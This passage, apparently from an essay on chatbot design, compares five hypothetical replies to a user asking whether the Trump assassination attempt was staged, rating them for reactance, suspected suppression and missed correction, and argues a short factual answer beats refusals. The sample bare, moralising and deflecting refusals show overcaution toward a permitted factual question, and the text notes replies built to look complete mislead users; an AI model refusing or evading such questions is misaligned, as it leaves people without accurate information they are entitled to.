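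There is a case for openness regardless of that calculation, because a reply designed to look complete when it isn't misleads the user, even if she never finds out and rates it highly.

### One question, five replies

The woman asks whether Trump staged the attempt on his life. These are five replies a chatbot could give:

- Bare refusal: "I can't help with that."
- Moralising refusal: "I won't discuss this. Spreading rumours about an attempted murder is irresponsible."
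- Search link: "I can't discuss that, but you could try a search engine."
- Reasoned refusal: "I don't discuss who was behind attacks on politicians of any party, because I've given wrong answers about them before."
- Short factual answer: "There's no evidence that anyone staged it. A gunman fired from a nearby roof, killed a man in the crowd and was shot dead. Investigators found serious security failures, but his motive is still unclear. I've left out how he made the explosives found in his car, because that could help someone copy him."

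In the table, E marks judgements based mainly on experiments, and T marks those based mainly on theory. None of the experiments tested these exact replies or their effect on belief after a refusal.

| Reply | Reactance | Inference of suppression | Missed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Moderate (E) | High if the chatbot answers similar questions (T) | Complete (E) |
| Moralising refusal | Probably the highest (E) | About the same as a bare refusal (T) | Almost complete (E) |
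| Search link | A little lower than a bare refusal (E) | About the same as a bare refusal (T) | Depends on the results, which may strengthen the belief (E) |
| Reasoned refusal | A little lower than a bare refusal, if refusals are rare (E) | Lower if she can check the reason (T) | Complete (E) |
| Short factual answer | Low, unless she resents being contradicted (T) | Low (E) | Small (E) |

Of the E judgements, those in the first column have the weakest evidence. It comes from chatbot users' ratings of their frustration, which is only partly reactance, and from health messages that gave people orders. The evidence for the last column is stronger. People who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their minds, and a chatbot that appealed to feelings without giving evidence changed them only slightly.

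The search link and the reasoned refusal are hard to rank. For a heavily reported event, a search will probably find good journalism, so the link could recover much of the correction lost by refusing. An hour after an attack, or for a search phrase that only believers use, the reasoned refusal is safer. A chatbot could also combine them by giving its reason and naming one reliable report.

The short factual answer does best overall, but not in every respect for every user. Someone already convinced that Trump staged the shooting may be angrier at "There's no evidence" than at a refusal that takes no side, since polite disagreement can also provoke reactance. However, the factual answer does give them a claim they can dispute.

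This answer leaves out instructions for making explosives, which have no bearing on whether the shooting was staged, so the omission gives her little reason for suspicion. If the chatbot had withheld how the gunman got onto the roof, it would have been refusing to discuss the point that makes people suspect the Secret Service. A company might consider both details dangerous, but how he got onto the roof is worth including if news reports have already described it, because withholding it would protect nobody.

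In the first hours after an attack, the chatbot may not have enough facts for such an answer. It could still reply that nobody has yet established who was responsible, that early reports are often wrong, and that a lack of information this early is normal and not a sign of a cover-up. Gemini made similar points in the debunking dialogues about the Trump shooting, and people became less sure there was a conspiracy.
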